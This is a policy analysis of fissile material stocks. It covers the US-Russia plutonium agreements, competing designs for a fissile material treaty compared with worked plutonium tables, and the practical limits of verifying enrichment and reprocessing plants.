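In the 1990s Russia still ran three plutonium production reactors because they supplied heat and electricity to Siberian cities. In the first agreement on plutonium, in 1997, Russia promised the United States to keep the reactors' new plutonium out of weapons and to store it where American inspectors could monitor it, but not to dispose of any. Kristensen and Korda put the stored plutonium at 15 tonnes, enough for about 3,750 warheads. IPFM's *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (2008) gives 18 tonnes, counting from 1994. The last reactor closed in April 2010.

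This agreement was in effect a small cutoff treaty, with inspections of the plutonium the reactors produced after the promise. It apparently remains in force, but IPFM thinks it unlikely that the Americans still inspect the store. The plutonium is still weapon-grade, so Russia could quickly use it in weapons if it broke its promise.

In 2000 the two governments signed the more ambitious Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. As amended in 2010, it committed each of them to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 8,500 warheads, mainly by using it as reactor fuel. Of Russia's 34 tonnes, 25 came from dismantled weapons and the other 9 presumably came from plutonium covered by the 1997 agreement. Russia appears to have eliminated none of it, and has fuelled its breeder reactors with civilian plutonium instead.

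The United States dropped its plan to turn its share of the plutonium into reactor fuel and chose to dilute and bury it instead, without waiting for the Russian approval that the agreement required. Reif's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* reports that President Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its "inability" to meet its obligations.

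Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), treats this as one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States violated an agreement. He thinks Moscow cared little about the plutonium and a good deal about Washington ignoring a legal duty. His criticism of American conduct seems fair, but according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the agreement was never in force because Russia never officially published its 2011 law ratifying it.

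### Does Russia's pledge still stand?

Russia formally left the agreement on 27 October 2025, but the plutonium may still be barred from military use. Putin's 2016 decree suspending the agreement also barred any military use of the material. Kristensen and Korda think the 2025 withdrawal law may have renounced that pledge, while IPFM thinks it still applies.

IPFM's reading fits the text better. The law, which IPFM translated as *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), only denounces the agreement and its two protocols and does not mention the presidential decree. But the pledge now rests on that decree, which the president can revoke with another one, and no outside inspectors check whether Russia is keeping the pledge.

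The 25 tonnes from dismantled weapons are in a secure store at Mayak, in the Urals, which Russia built with substantial American funding and technical help (NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024)). Despite this help, the United States never obtained lasting inspection of the store's contents.

### The United States takes surplus plutonium back

President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), halted the dilute-and-dispose programme, except for the plutonium that the federal government is legally required to remove from South Carolina, about 9.5 tonnes according to IPFM (2025). The programme had barely begun. The government approved 6 tonnes for dilution in 2016 but did not send the first shipment to its underground repository until December 2022.

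The United States' annual reports list 4.7 tonnes of plutonium as disposed of by the end of 2022 and 5.3 tonnes by the end of 2024. Even if all of that 0.6-tonne increase counted towards the 34 tonnes the United States had promised Russia it would dispose of, finishing at that rate would have taken more than a century.

The order told the Department of Energy to offer surplus plutonium to companies to make reactor fuel instead of burying it. The department has identified 19.7 tonnes for this. If reactors eventually use it, the result will be harder to reverse than burial and closer to what Russia originally agreed to.

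The rest may go back to the weapon programme. The department's 2027 budget request says the department will need some surplus warhead cores and other weapon-grade plutonium for defence, and is trying to reclassify this material as "vital to defense needs". The department is also transferring equipment meant for plutonium disposal to the factories that will make new plutonium cores.

The department has not said how much plutonium it wants to return to the weapon stock. If the 19.7 tonnes for industry all come from the 49.4 tonnes declared excess, about 30 tonnes remain, of which up to 9.5 may leave South Carolina as waste. The government could reclassify up to 20 or 30 tonnes, depending on how much leaves as waste. Reclassifying all of it would increase the American weapon stock of 38.4 tonnes by half or more.

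The United States does not seem to need so much, since its current military stockpile contains only about 15 tonnes. Perhaps the department values the existing cores more than the metal in them, because it could reuse them instead of making new ones. In October 2025 Podvig was certain that neither country would use the plutonium covered by their agreement in weapons, because both had far more than they needed. The American request does not prove him wrong, but a government with more than enough has still taken surplus material back.

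The same order directed the department to revise its policy on excess uranium to take account of nuclear weapons modernisation. Some of the remaining surplus HEU could therefore return to the weapon programme too.

### Inspections that never began

The Trilateral Initiative was meant to prevent this kind of reversal. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a system for placing the two countries' weapon material under permanent inspection, even while it was still in a secret form. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that existing arrangements were too weak for this. In 1993 the United States had put 10 tonnes of HEU and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, but it could have withdrawn them at any time.

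By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model text. They had also essentially settled how inspections would start at the Mayak store and at a similar one in South Carolina. Their joint working group found no technical obstacle. In 2002 they declared the project a success and closed it. Each country was left to sign its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did.

Shea blames a lack of support from the new Bush and Putin administrations, and says the separate plutonium agreement had already drawn attention away. The governments put their effort into that more ambitious agreement, which promised disposal but had no provision for inspecting material in secret form. They achieved neither disposal nor inspection. Only 3 tonnes of American excess plutonium are under IAEA safeguards today.

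### British and French steps

France ended large-scale production of plutonium for weapons in 1992, and President Chirac announced the permanent closure of its military production plants in 1996. France is now dismantling its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte and its reprocessing plant at Marcoule. Few other steps would make it as hard to resume production. The French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026) describes these closures in an information panel as a quantitative freeze on arsenals.

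That description was already out of date. On 2 March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its arsenal. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, then said that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War, and that this stock was "fully sufficient" for the new warheads (IPFM, *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials*, 2026).

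France had cut its arsenal to about half its Cold War maximum without eliminating the fissile material. Its plutonium would allow a very large increase in warheads, but its HEU might run out sooner. IPFM estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 5 tonnes of HEU. At that rate, the lower estimate of the French stock, 6 to 10 tonnes, would be enough for 360 to 600 warheads in total.

Britain has mainly disclosed information about its stocks. It published a history of its military plutonium in 2000 and declared in 2006 that it had held 21.9 tonnes of military HEU in 2002. It has also shut both of its large civilian reprocessing plants, the second in 2022, so its stock of civilian plutonium has stopped growing. These steps made the British stocks easier to estimate but did not eliminate any weapon material.

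### Voluntary plutonium reports

In the widest and least demanding arrangement, nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon states, pledged to report their civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year. The reports are known as INFCIRC/549, the number of the document that contains them. The American reports also list weapon-programme plutonium that the government has declared excess.

The reports for the end of 2024 cover 379 tonnes, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*. International inspectors safeguard only 146 tonnes. The reports are a valuable source on the rest, but outsiders mostly have to trust them. Reporting also does not limit the stocks, which grew by about 5 tonnes during 2024, roughly ninety times what the world's weapon programmes add in a year.

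States can easily stop reporting because they face no penalty for doing so. The United States did not submit a report for 2023, though it resumed the following year. China has not reported for any year after 2016, when it declared 40.9 kg.

China's silence matters more now than it did at first. Kristensen and Korda list two new Chinese reprocessing plants that appear complete, each designed to handle 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At full capacity, the two could separate about 4 tonnes of plutonium a year, more than China's estimated weapon stock. Neither is known to be operating, and such plants often run well below capacity.

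China is also starting up reactors that could make plutonium. Zhang, who follows China's nuclear industry for IPFM, wrote in late 2026 that the second of two large breeder reactors had probably begun trial operation. Both seem to use Russian fuel, and the supply terms bar China from using the resulting plutonium for military purposes. But without the annual reports, other governments have less information about how much plutonium China separates and where it goes.

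### Why uranium cuts succeeded and plutonium cuts failed

Russia and the United States each had more uranium and plutonium than they could use in weapons, and they negotiated over both in the 1990s. Russia earned billions of dollars from its surplus uranium and delivered all of it. Neither country stood to earn much from its surplus plutonium, and almost all of it remains. Having a surplus was therefore not enough to make them reduce their stocks.

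Money was probably only one reason for the difference. Diluting uranium was also technically simple, and Russian plants could do it with equipment they already had. The United States diluted well over 100 tonnes without a foreign buyer. But payment surely helped the Russian programme survive the dispute of the late 1990s and the attacks in parliament, and the plutonium agreement had nothing similar to sustain it when relations worsened.

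Promises to keep material out of weapons have been less durable, although no state is known to have put pledged material back into a warhead. They seem to last as long as a government has no use for the material. The American pledge is now in doubt because the weapon programme wants some of the material back, and Russia's depends on one man's decree. Permanent inspections might have made both pledges harder to abandon, but they never began.

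The uranium deal would be difficult to repeat today. Russia and the United States still have large surpluses, but Russia has said it wants its excess uranium for its own reactors, and both countries are modernising their arsenals. China, India and Pakistan are expanding theirs and do not regard their weapon material as surplus, so money alone probably would not persuade them to sell it.

Governments that want to handle stocks separately can point to one very large success, which ended in 2013. A cutoff-only treaty would not have prevented any of the later reversals, because they all involve material that already existed. France's 2015 draft treaty would have barred the United States from taking back its surplus plutonium if Washington had declared the material under the treaty. The draft would not have stopped France from reusing its own plutonium, which it appears never to have declared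 excess.

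## What would a treaty that covers stocks require of each state?

Most of the treaty designs that cover existing stocks would exclude material in warheads. They differ mainly over how they treat reserves held for weapons, material that states have declared excess, and civilian plutonium. The United States, Russia, India and Pakistan together hold about 295 tonnes of plutonium. A treaty that only banned production would cover none of it, and a moderate design would cover about 167 tonnes. Pakistan's proposal could cover up to 261 tonnes, but probably none of Pakistan's plutonium.

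### Designs that leave the weapon reserve alone

A treaty that only bans production, like the American draft of 2006, asks nothing of a state about the material it already has.

In a 2008 conference paper that BASIC summarises, former US official Robert Einhorn suggested that a treaty might also need to cover civilian and naval material, because terrorists could get hold of it. He also proposed a Fissile Material Control Initiative to coordinate voluntary declarations and reductions. It could begin while a cutoff treaty was out of reach and continue alongside one later. An advantage is that no member of the Conference on Disarmament could block it, but a state could also stop volunteering at any time, as the United States has begun to do with its surplus plutonium.

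South Africa argues in Geneva for a treaty that covers stocks, but the plan it submitted in 2002 would require less than its speeches suggest. The plan consists of a ten-page working paper from May, *The possible scope and requirements of the fissile material treaty (FMT)* (2002), and a diagram from August, *Alcance y disposiciones posibles del Tratado sobre el material fisible* (2002). The diagram excludes from the treaty any material in weapons or weapon programmes, as well as fuel for naval reactors. Inspectors would have no access to weapon factories, weapon stores or naval reactors.

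Under this plan, the treaty would cover weapon material only after a nuclear-armed state had taken a disarmament step and declared the material excess. Special verification rules would apply while the state converted the material from its weapon composition and shape, and ordinary safeguards would apply afterward. The nuclear-armed states would therefore decide how much weapon material the treaty covered.

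The diagram is unclear about civilian plutonium that a state separated earlier without safeguards. Inspectors would have access to every facility containing "special nuclear material", which suggests they would see it. However, the diagram lists categories for new material and for material already under safeguards, but none that obviously fits India's 11 tonnes. South Africa may not have minded leaving such questions open. In May 2006 its representative, Glaudine Mtshali, said the scope should come out of the negotiations like every other part of the treaty, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Discusses Scope of a Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty* (2006).

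### A lock on everything outside the weapon programme

The most carefully explained of the moderate designs is the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* (2009), document CD/1878 in the Conference's numbering. Each state would have to declare to the IAEA, and promise never to use in weapons, all fissile material in these categories:

- material in its civilian nuclear sector
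- material it has declared excess to all military needs
- material it has declared for use in military reactors, which includes naval fuel and fuel for reactors that make tritium, a gas used in warheads

Before joining, a state would decide which fissile material to keep available for weapons, and the rest would go under safeguards. It would not have to declare how much it had kept. The preamble only encourages states to make further agreements on declaring and reducing their weapon stocks.

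The panel's main argument for the lock is that covering old and new civilian plutonium together is simpler in practice. A verified cutoff has to put new civilian plutonium under safeguards in any case. If old civilian plutonium stayed exempt, operators would have to keep the two apart in the same plants for as long as the treaty lasted, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

A state could get around the lock by moving material into its weapon stock just before joining. The panel's explanatory notes partly address this. Under them, plutonium containing less than 90% plutonium-239 should count as civilian, because the panel knows of no state that separated such material mainly for weapons. This rule would cover India's reactor-grade plutonium however India classified it. But the rule appears only in the notes, so negotiators would have to add it to the treaty articles. It also would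 not cover weapon-grade plutonium that the United States or Russia took back into its weapon stock before joining.

Another article would make reductions permanent by requiring any state that cut its weapons stockpile to declare the recovered material excess. If this rule had bound France in the 1990s, France could not now plan to build new warheads from the plutonium in its old ones. A state could still replace an old warhead with a new one, since that does not reduce the stockpile. The rule might make some governments slower to cut, because they would lose the material for good, and a government worried about this could keep its old warheads in storage.

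The promise would take effect before inspections begin. The draft gives states up to 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement and a further 18 months to bring it into force, with both periods in brackets for negotiators to change. States might therefore have to trust each other to keep the promise for around two years.

Some governments had already suggested parts of this design. In the 2006 debate, Japan left open whether the treaty should cover weapon stocks, but wanted it to stop states from diverting other stocks to weapons or transferring weapon material. Germany wanted the treaty to prevent states from increasing their weapon stocks in any way, including by reusing other material.

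### A framework with a separate protocol on stocks

In June 2010 Brazil's foreign minister told the Conference that a treaty also had to address existing stocks (UN Geneva, 2010). In a working paper that month, CD/1888, Brazil tried to make this possible without first asking other governments to agree to it.

Carlos Duarte of the Brazilian foreign ministry explained the proposed structure in July, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final record of the one thousand one hundred and eighty-ninth plenary meeting* (2010). An umbrella treaty would contain the aims, definitions and membership rules. A production protocol would ban making new material for weapons. A stocks protocol would deal with material that states had already made for weapons, but negotiators would still have to decide which material it covered and to what extent.

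*Proposal for a Framework Agreement Structure of a Treaty on Fissile Material* (2018), by the Brazilian diplomat Câmara and the Princeton University researcher Mian, would have every state report its fissile material stocks each year, perhaps starting from the date it stopped producing for weapons. Its production protocol would also put civilian and excess material under safeguards, much as the 2009 draft would. Câmara and Mian estimate that these safeguards would cover about half of the world's fissile material, measured by the number of weapons it could make. Based on 2025 stocks, the share is a little under half.

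The stocks protocol would require states to declare as excess the material from warheads they have dismantled and from those awaiting dismantlement, and to open that material to inspection. Including warheads already dismantled could matter a great deal, because Russia and the United States took apart large numbers of them after the Cold War, and much of their present reserve probably came from those warheads. Câmara and Mian expect the protocol to bring weapon stocks down to what current arsenals need. That would happen only if most of the reserve came from dismantled warheads, and outsiders cannot tell how much did.

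Câmara compares the plan with the 1992 UN convention on climate change, under which governments agreed on general aims and later negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. By February 2018 the convention had 197 parties, Kyoto had 192 and 174 states had ratified Paris. As these numbers show, a state can join a framework without joining the agreements that follow. Two states own four-fifths of the world's fissile material, so a stocks protocol could have 190 parties and still not cover most of the material.

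The outcome therefore depends on whether a state could join the production protocol without joining the one on stocks, which Brazil left to the negotiators. If states could join the production protocol alone, the result might be a cutoff-only treaty, with the largest holders never signing the protocol on stocks. If states had to join both, those holders would probably refuse both.

### Pakistan's annex, row by row

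Pakistan's 2015 working paper, CD/2036, ends with a table of six categories of fissile material and a proposed rule for each. The table is more specific than anything Brazil or South Africa proposed.

| Category | Existing stock | New production |
|---|---|---|
| In deployed warheads, or in warhead components in storage | Untouched, left to talks on a nuclear weapons convention | Banned |
| For weapons but not yet weaponised | "Mutual & balanced reductions", regional or global | Banned |
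| From retired warheads, or in warheads awaiting dismantlement | Verification, so that it cannot return to weapons | Banned |
| Declared excess | Verification | Banned |
| For naval reactors and other permitted military uses | Verification | Allowed under verification |
| Civilian | Verification | Allowed under verification |

Under the terms in the top row, a state would keep its warheads and their material until governments negotiated a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states show no sign of negotiating one.

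The next row, the most demanding, covers material set aside for new warheads, for refurbishing old ones, or as a strategic reserve. It also covers material from unsafeguarded plants, unless the owner has designated that material as civilian or naval. India's reactor-grade plutonium fits this last category. India could no longer call the plutonium civilian while keeping inspectors away from it. It would have to either designate the plutonium as civilian and accept inspections under the bottom row, or negotiate reductions.

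Pakistan had asked for more in June 2014, when, according to IPFM, Ambassador Akram's first preference was to put the whole unweaponised reserve under safeguards. This would have frozen every arsenal, since no state would have had spare material. As a fallback, he proposed reducing reserves to the lowest level needed to maintain arsenals safely. The 2015 paper keeps only the reductions, and their stated purpose is to correct "existing asymmetries" between states. The newer version demands less of states that want a working reserve, and it is more openly about India.

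Under the requirement in the row on retired warheads, Britain and France could no longer return old warhead material to the weapon stock. States could still use this material as civilian or naval fuel. The requirements in the remaining rows resemble those in the 2009 draft. Excess, naval and civilian material would come under inspection, and states could produce new material only for naval and civilian uses.

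The paper would also require all nuclear-weapon states to give a full, verifiable account of material missing from their records, a demand that does not appear in the table. This is hard to reconcile with leaving warheads untouched, because to show that nothing is missing, a state has to show how much material it produced and where it all went, including what went into warheads.

### Why Pakistan would give up so little

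Pakistan has no declared excess material, no naval fuel, no known retired warheads and no separated civilian plutonium. All its material therefore falls into the top two rows of the table, and the other four would require nothing of it. The wording of the top row suits Pakistan well.

Pakistan is not thought to deploy any of its 170 warheads, so its whole stock would be open to reductions if the paper exempted only deployed warheads. The paper avoids this by also exempting "warhead components in storage". A state could use this exemption to choose how much material to protect, by casting spare plutonium or HEU into warhead cores before the treaty took effect and counting the cores as components.

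The row on reductions contains no formula, so Pakistan could refuse any cut it considered unbalanced. The paper also proposes an executive council that decides everything by consensus, with a permanent seat for each major stakeholder, and a treaty of limited duration that is renewed by consensus. Pakistan has effectively asked to keep the veto it has in the Conference once the treaty is in place.

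This doesn't make Pakistan's proposal insincere, because Russia and the United States would also keep their warheads and every nuclear-armed state would have the same right to store components. But Pakistan would lose little under almost any reading of its paper, while India would lose its most valuable option.

### Full international control

Greenpeace's *Proposed Draft Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Materials for Nuclear Weapons* (2004) is the most far-reaching design. It would require each party to submit all its weapon-usable material to international verification and control, with no exemption for warheads or naval fuel.

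The draft would also ban far more production than the other designs. Parties could not separate plutonium for any purpose, enrich uranium above 20% even for submarines, or make plutonium into reactor fuel. Within 60 days, they would have to close every plant that had made weapon-usable material or could make it. Read literally, this would shut down most of the world's enrichment plants, since a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel could in principle make highly enriched uranium. The draft refers to an annex listing the plants covered, but the published text does not include it.

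Greenpeace's draft treaty would make it illegal to make new weapons, because the "processing" it bans includes weapon manufacture. It would not require states to destroy anything, and it sets no date for dismantling warheads or diluting uranium. Old weapons would remain under some form of outside control, which the draft hardly describes.

The treaty would take effect after any thirty states had ratified it, allow no reservations and last indefinitely. It could therefore enter into force without any nuclear-armed members, and would then control almost none of the material it is meant to cover.

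### The same plutonium under each design

A worked example makes these differences easier to see. The amounts come from Kristensen and Korda, with plutonium stocks for the start of 2025 and warhead numbers for January 2026. The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Every warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium.
- All warheads in military stockpiles count as weaponised, whether deployed or in storage.
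- Plutonium in retired warheads belongs to the weapon total and not to the declared excess.
- Russia's excess consists of the 25 tonnes at Mayak and the 15 tonnes from its last production reactors.

What remains after subtracting the warheads is the unweaponised reserve. For the United States, this is:

38.4 t − (3,700 + 1,342) × 0.004 t = 18.2 t

Sorting each state's plutonium into Pakistan's categories gives the following, in tonnes:

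| Category | United States | Russia | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In warheads | 14.8 | 17.6 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Unweaponised reserve | 18.2 | 66.3 | 0 | 0 |
| In retired warheads | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared excess | 49.4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian | 0 | 66.1 | 11.4 | 0 |

This table has no naval row because naval reactors use uranium. At 4 kg each, Indian and Pakistani warheads would need slightly more plutonium than the two countries are thought to have, so the table counts all their weapon plutonium as being in warheads. Russia's categories add up to 194 tonnes, one more than its listed total, because of rounding.

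The next table shows how many tonnes of existing plutonium each treaty design would cover. Plutonium counts as covered if the state would have to declare it, open it to inspection, keep it out of weapons or reduce the stock.

| Design | United States | Russia | India | Pakistan | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production ban only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Einhorn's voluntary initiative | 49 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 115 |
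| South Africa, 2002 | 49 | 40–106 | 0–11 | 0 | 89–167 |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2009 | 49 | 106 | 11 | 0 | 167 |
| Brazil's framework, with the 2018 details | 55–73 | 110–177 | 11 | 0 | 176–261 |
| Pakistan, 2015 | 55–73 | 110–177 | 11 | 0 | 176–261 |
| Greenpeace, 2004 | 88 | 194 | 12 | 0.6 | 295 |

The figures for Einhorn's initiative assume that states would volunteer what they already report to the IAEA. The range for South Africa's plan depends on whether the plan covers old civilian plutonium. For Brazil's framework, the higher figures assume that the whole reserve came from dismantled warheads, and the lower figures assume that none of it did. The table leaves out the annual reports that Câmara and Mian propose, which would require every state, including Pakistan, to declare its whole stock.

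The lower figures for Pakistan's proposal reflect the wording about components. If Russia and the United States store their reserves as warhead cores, or recast them in time, they could claim the same protection as Pakistan. About 84 tonnes would then be exempt from reductions, and the proposal would cover only ten tonnes more than the 2009 draft. The wording that protects Pakistan's stock could therefore prevent most of the disarmament promised in the paper.

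Even if the reserves were open to reductions, "balanced" could mean several things. If Russia and the United States each cut half, Russia would give up 33 tonnes and the United States 9. If they cut equal amounts, each could give up to 18 tonnes, leaving the United States with nothing and Russia with 48. If they cut to equal levels, Russia could give up 48 tonnes before the United States gave up any. Pakistan's wish to correct asymmetries points towards equal levels, which the state with more material has most reason to reject.

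### What changes the results

The amount of plutonium assumed per warhead has a limited effect on the reserves. At 3 kg, the American reserve rises from 18 to 23 tonnes and the Russian from 66 to 72. India would have a reserve of about 160 kg and Pakistan about 110 kg, enough for several dozen warheads each. At 5 kg, the American reserve falls to 13 tonnes and the Russian to 61. The result for the 2009 draft does not change, because that draft does not cover the weapon stock.

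How states label their material would affect how much a treaty covers. Before joining, the United States could move up to 30 tonnes of surplus plutonium back into its weapon programme. Russia could do the same with the 25 tonnes at Mayak, and India could declare its reactor-grade plutonium a weapon reserve. If all three did so, the 2009 draft would cover about 100 tonnes instead of 167. Adopting the 90% rule would bring India's plutonium back in. An early agreement that fixed today's labels could be worth more than a stricter one reached after states had relabelled their stocks.

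The estimate of India's civilian plutonium is also uncertain by 6 tonnes either way, so the treaty designs that include this plutonium would cover between 5 and 17 tonnes in India.

Leaving out HEU causes the biggest distortion because it hides Pakistan's spare material, which is enough for about 200 warheads. If Pakistan's existing warheads use all its plutonium, only about 15 of them need HEU, and about 5 tonnes of HEU remain in reserve. If they all use HEU, the reserve is 0.62 tonnes of plutonium and a little over one tonne of HEU.

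Under Pakistan's own proposal, this reserve would be subject to reductions unless Pakistan stored it as components. India has no HEU for weapons, so a cut to equal levels of HEU would fall entirely on Pakistan. Pakistan would presumably want to count HEU and plutonium together and include India's civilian plutonium. India could reply that any regional balance must include China, which has about four times as much weapon plutonium as India. The two governments could spend years on what to count before discussing the size of any cuts.

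Designs that look alike in the plutonium table also differ in how much HEU they cover. The 2009 draft would cover all 115 tonnes of American HEU outside the weapon programme and India's 6 tonnes of naval HEU. South Africa's plan exempts naval material, so it would cover none of the Indian stock and only about 30 tonnes of the American one.

### Which objections would remain?

Pakistan's strongest objection to a cutoff is India's uninspected plutonium. The 2009 draft would address this objection, as would Brazil's framework with the 2018 details. The clause on civilian material in France's draft treaty (2015) would largely address it too. A plain production ban would not, and India could ignore a voluntary initiative. The moderate designs would not cut India's weapon stock, but by current estimates India has hardly any spare weapon plutonium to cut.

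States without nuclear weapons would get less from these designs. On the day the 2009 draft took effect, the American weapon programme would still have enough plutonium for about 9,600 warheads and the Russian one enough for 22,000. At the July 2010 meeting where Duarte spoke, Indonesia's ambassador said that some nuclear-weapon states had so much material that a cutoff would have no practical effect on how many weapons they could make. Keeping civilian material out of weapons would not resolve his objection, but Brazil's stocks protocol might if the states with large stocks joined it.

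Governments that want to keep their stocks secret should find the 2009 draft fairly easy to accept, since it would require them to declare only the material they had set aside for uses other than weapons. The annual reports in the 2018 version of Brazil's plan would be much harder for China to accept, and harder still for Israel. Pakistan's demand for a full accounting would be difficult for both countries too, and could be awkward for Pakistan itself.

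The proposals split differently on naval fuel. South Africa's plan would exempt it, which would satisfy the navies. The 2009 draft and Pakistan's paper would let navies keep using HEU but would require some assurance that none of it went into weapons. Greenpeace's draft would forbid making more HEU, which would eventually force the American, Russian, British and Indian navies to redesign their reactors.

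The Greenpeace draft addresses the disarmament argument more fully than any other design. It also addresses Algeria's 2006 concern that terrorists could obtain material from stockpiles without outside monitoring. But it addresses almost none of the nuclear-armed states' objections and would create new opponents such as Japan, which has spent decades building a large reprocessing plant.

Brazil's framework deals with a different problem, the fear of starting talks on the wrong terms. It would give both sides' demands a place in the text. But in its 2015 paper, Pakistan says that its security leaves it "no room for flexibility or ambiguity", and a stocks protocol would be ambiguous until it was written. The nuclear-weapon states would have to accept in advance that weapon stocks belong somewhere in the treaty.

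Podvig expects the elimination of weapon material to follow the same route whether or not a treaty covers stocks. That seems plausible for the American and Russian reserves, because both governments would have to agree to any cut under either kind of treaty. It is less true of civilian and excess plutonium, because a binding promise would limit what a government could lawfully do if it later wanted the material back.

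## Can either kind of treaty be verified?

Under either kind of treaty, inspectors could verify a production ban fairly well at known plants but much less well at hidden ones. They could also check most duties on civilian and excess material, but they could not prove that Russia or the United States had declared all its weapon material. If the treaty left out weapon stocks, a state could pass off newly made material as old. The United States concluded in 2004 that meaningful verification was unrealistic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty FMCT Fact Sheet* (2023) reports continuing doubts in Russia, the United States and elsewhere about how effective, intrusive and expensive inspections would be.

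### Enrichment plants

Most enrichment plants make only low-enriched uranium, so inspectors mainly have to check that nobody is making highly enriched uranium (HEU) there. Centrifuge plants leak tiny amounts of uranium, which settles as dust. Inspectors wipe surfaces and send the swipes to a laboratory, which can measure the enrichment of single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, an HEU particle in a plant that has never made HEU would point to illicit production, unless it came in as contamination from elsewhere.

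Laboratory results from swipe samples take several weeks, so swipes alone can rarely meet the IAEA's goal of detecting HEU production within a month. The panel thinks one to three months is realistic, and good enough for states that already have large arsenals. Instruments fixed to the plant's pipes can show sooner whether the enrichment exceeds an agreed limit.

Under the standard inspection method for centrifuge plants, which dates from the early 1980s, nobody independently checked how much enrichment a plant did between visits. An operator could therefore feed in undeclared uranium and remove extra low-enriched uranium. A hidden plant could then finish the enrichment with far less work. Newer methods add flow monitors and random inspections at short notice.

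Plants that once made HEU are harder to verify because old HEU dust is still there. Inspectors could record the isotopic make-up of the old particles and look for any that don't match, or they could date the particles. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) expected this to work in Russia because it understood that Russian HEU production had ended in 1988. But the appendix that IPFM members wrote for Kristensen and Korda lists a set of centrifuges at Zelenogorsk that makes HEU for research and fast reactors. A fresh HEU particle would not show a violation at a plant that is allowed to make HEU, so inspectors there would have to measure all the HEU that comes out.

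### Reprocessing plants

At a reprocessing plant, operators chop up spent fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and collect the solution in a calibrated tank. Measuring the solution's volume and concentration there gives the first accurate figure for the plutonium entering the plant, with an error of between 0.3% and 1%. Until then, inspectors have only the reactor operator's calculation, which can be off by 10%. The plutonium is measured again after it has been purified.

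An operator could cheat by routing undeclared fuel around the tank, or by removing small amounts that disappear within the measurement error. Cameras and radiation detectors help against undeclared fuel. Slow removal is harder to catch, as the figures for Japan's large plant at Rokkasho show. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 1% plutonium:

8,000 kg of plutonium × 1% overall uncertainty = 80 kg

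That 80 kg is ten of the IAEA's significant quantities, or enough for 20 warheads at 4 kg each. The same percentage uncertainty at one of China's new 200-tonne plants would be about 20 kg a year, or five warheads. Inspectors could still detect cheating within this margin, since losses that always run in the same direction should eventually look suspicious. They can also take random samples of the solutions and check the plant's operating records.

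Rokkasho is also a favourable case because the IAEA could check the design and install instruments before workers poured concrete around the pipes. It can't do that at a plant that is already running. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko, 2017) points out that inspected plants in Japan, France and Britain have had accounting problems, most of which took a long time to discover.

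### How small a violation should inspectors look for?

The IAEA set its detection target at 8 kg of plutonium to catch a state making its first bomb. Podvig and colleagues argue that diverting 8 kg would have almost no effect on the military strength of a state with hundreds or thousands of warheads. But experienced weapon designers can make a warhead with less than 8 kg, so a treaty meant to detect the diversion of enough plutonium for even one warhead would need a lower target.

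One alternative is to tie the target to the size of the stock. According to *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (Podvig, Diakov et al., 2017), Russian, American and IAEA experts considered using 1% of a state's inventory during the Trilateral Initiative. Inspectors would then look for 880 kg of missing weapons plutonium in Russia and about 6 kg in Pakistan. This makes military sense, but Pakistan would be unlikely to accept it as non-discriminatory. A percentage target would also require states to declare their stocks and let others check the declarations, even under a treaty that placed no other duty on those stocks.

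### Hidden plants

A state that wanted to break a cutoff would probably avoid the inspected plants. The IAEA's Additional Protocol lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared sites and take samples there. Iran accepted these rules voluntarily from 2003 to 2006, and inspectors used them to detect enrichment experiments that Iran had not declared.

In a nuclear-armed state, a building that inspectors find suspicious might be a weapon factory containing military secrets. The usual response is managed access, in which the host may cover equipment and remove papers but must still help inspectors resolve their suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has detailed procedures for this, and they apply to military nuclear sites too. But the United States accepted the Additional Protocol with a national security exception, and by 2008 its Defense Department had used the exception to exempt all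 its sites. A cutoff treaty with an exception that broad would leave obvious places to hide a production plant.

Reactors are easier to find than centrifuges. Besides satellite images, inspectors might one day use neutrino detectors. Fission products emit neutrinos, which pass through almost anything. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) concludes that monitoring a known reactor from close by is now feasible. Finding an undeclared reactor from farther away may be possible in some cases after more research, but doing so from very long distances seems infeasible. Neutrino detectors would not help with enrichment plants, because no fission takes place there.

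North Korea shows how hard enrichment plants are to find. In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported only that the existence of a North Korean enrichment programme was in dispute. North Korea revealed a plant in 2010, and analysts believe it runs at least one more. Covering existing stocks would do little to make hidden plants easier to find, a problem that also affects the NPT.

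### Passing off new material as old

Another weakness of a cutoff-only treaty is that plutonium made before it could legally stay outside inspection. In Japan, any plutonium outside inspection is a violation, so inspectors only have to find it. If inspectors found 50 kg at a military laboratory in China, they would also have to show when China had separated it. They could not do so by comparing totals, because outsiders know China's weapon stock only to within about 600 kg.

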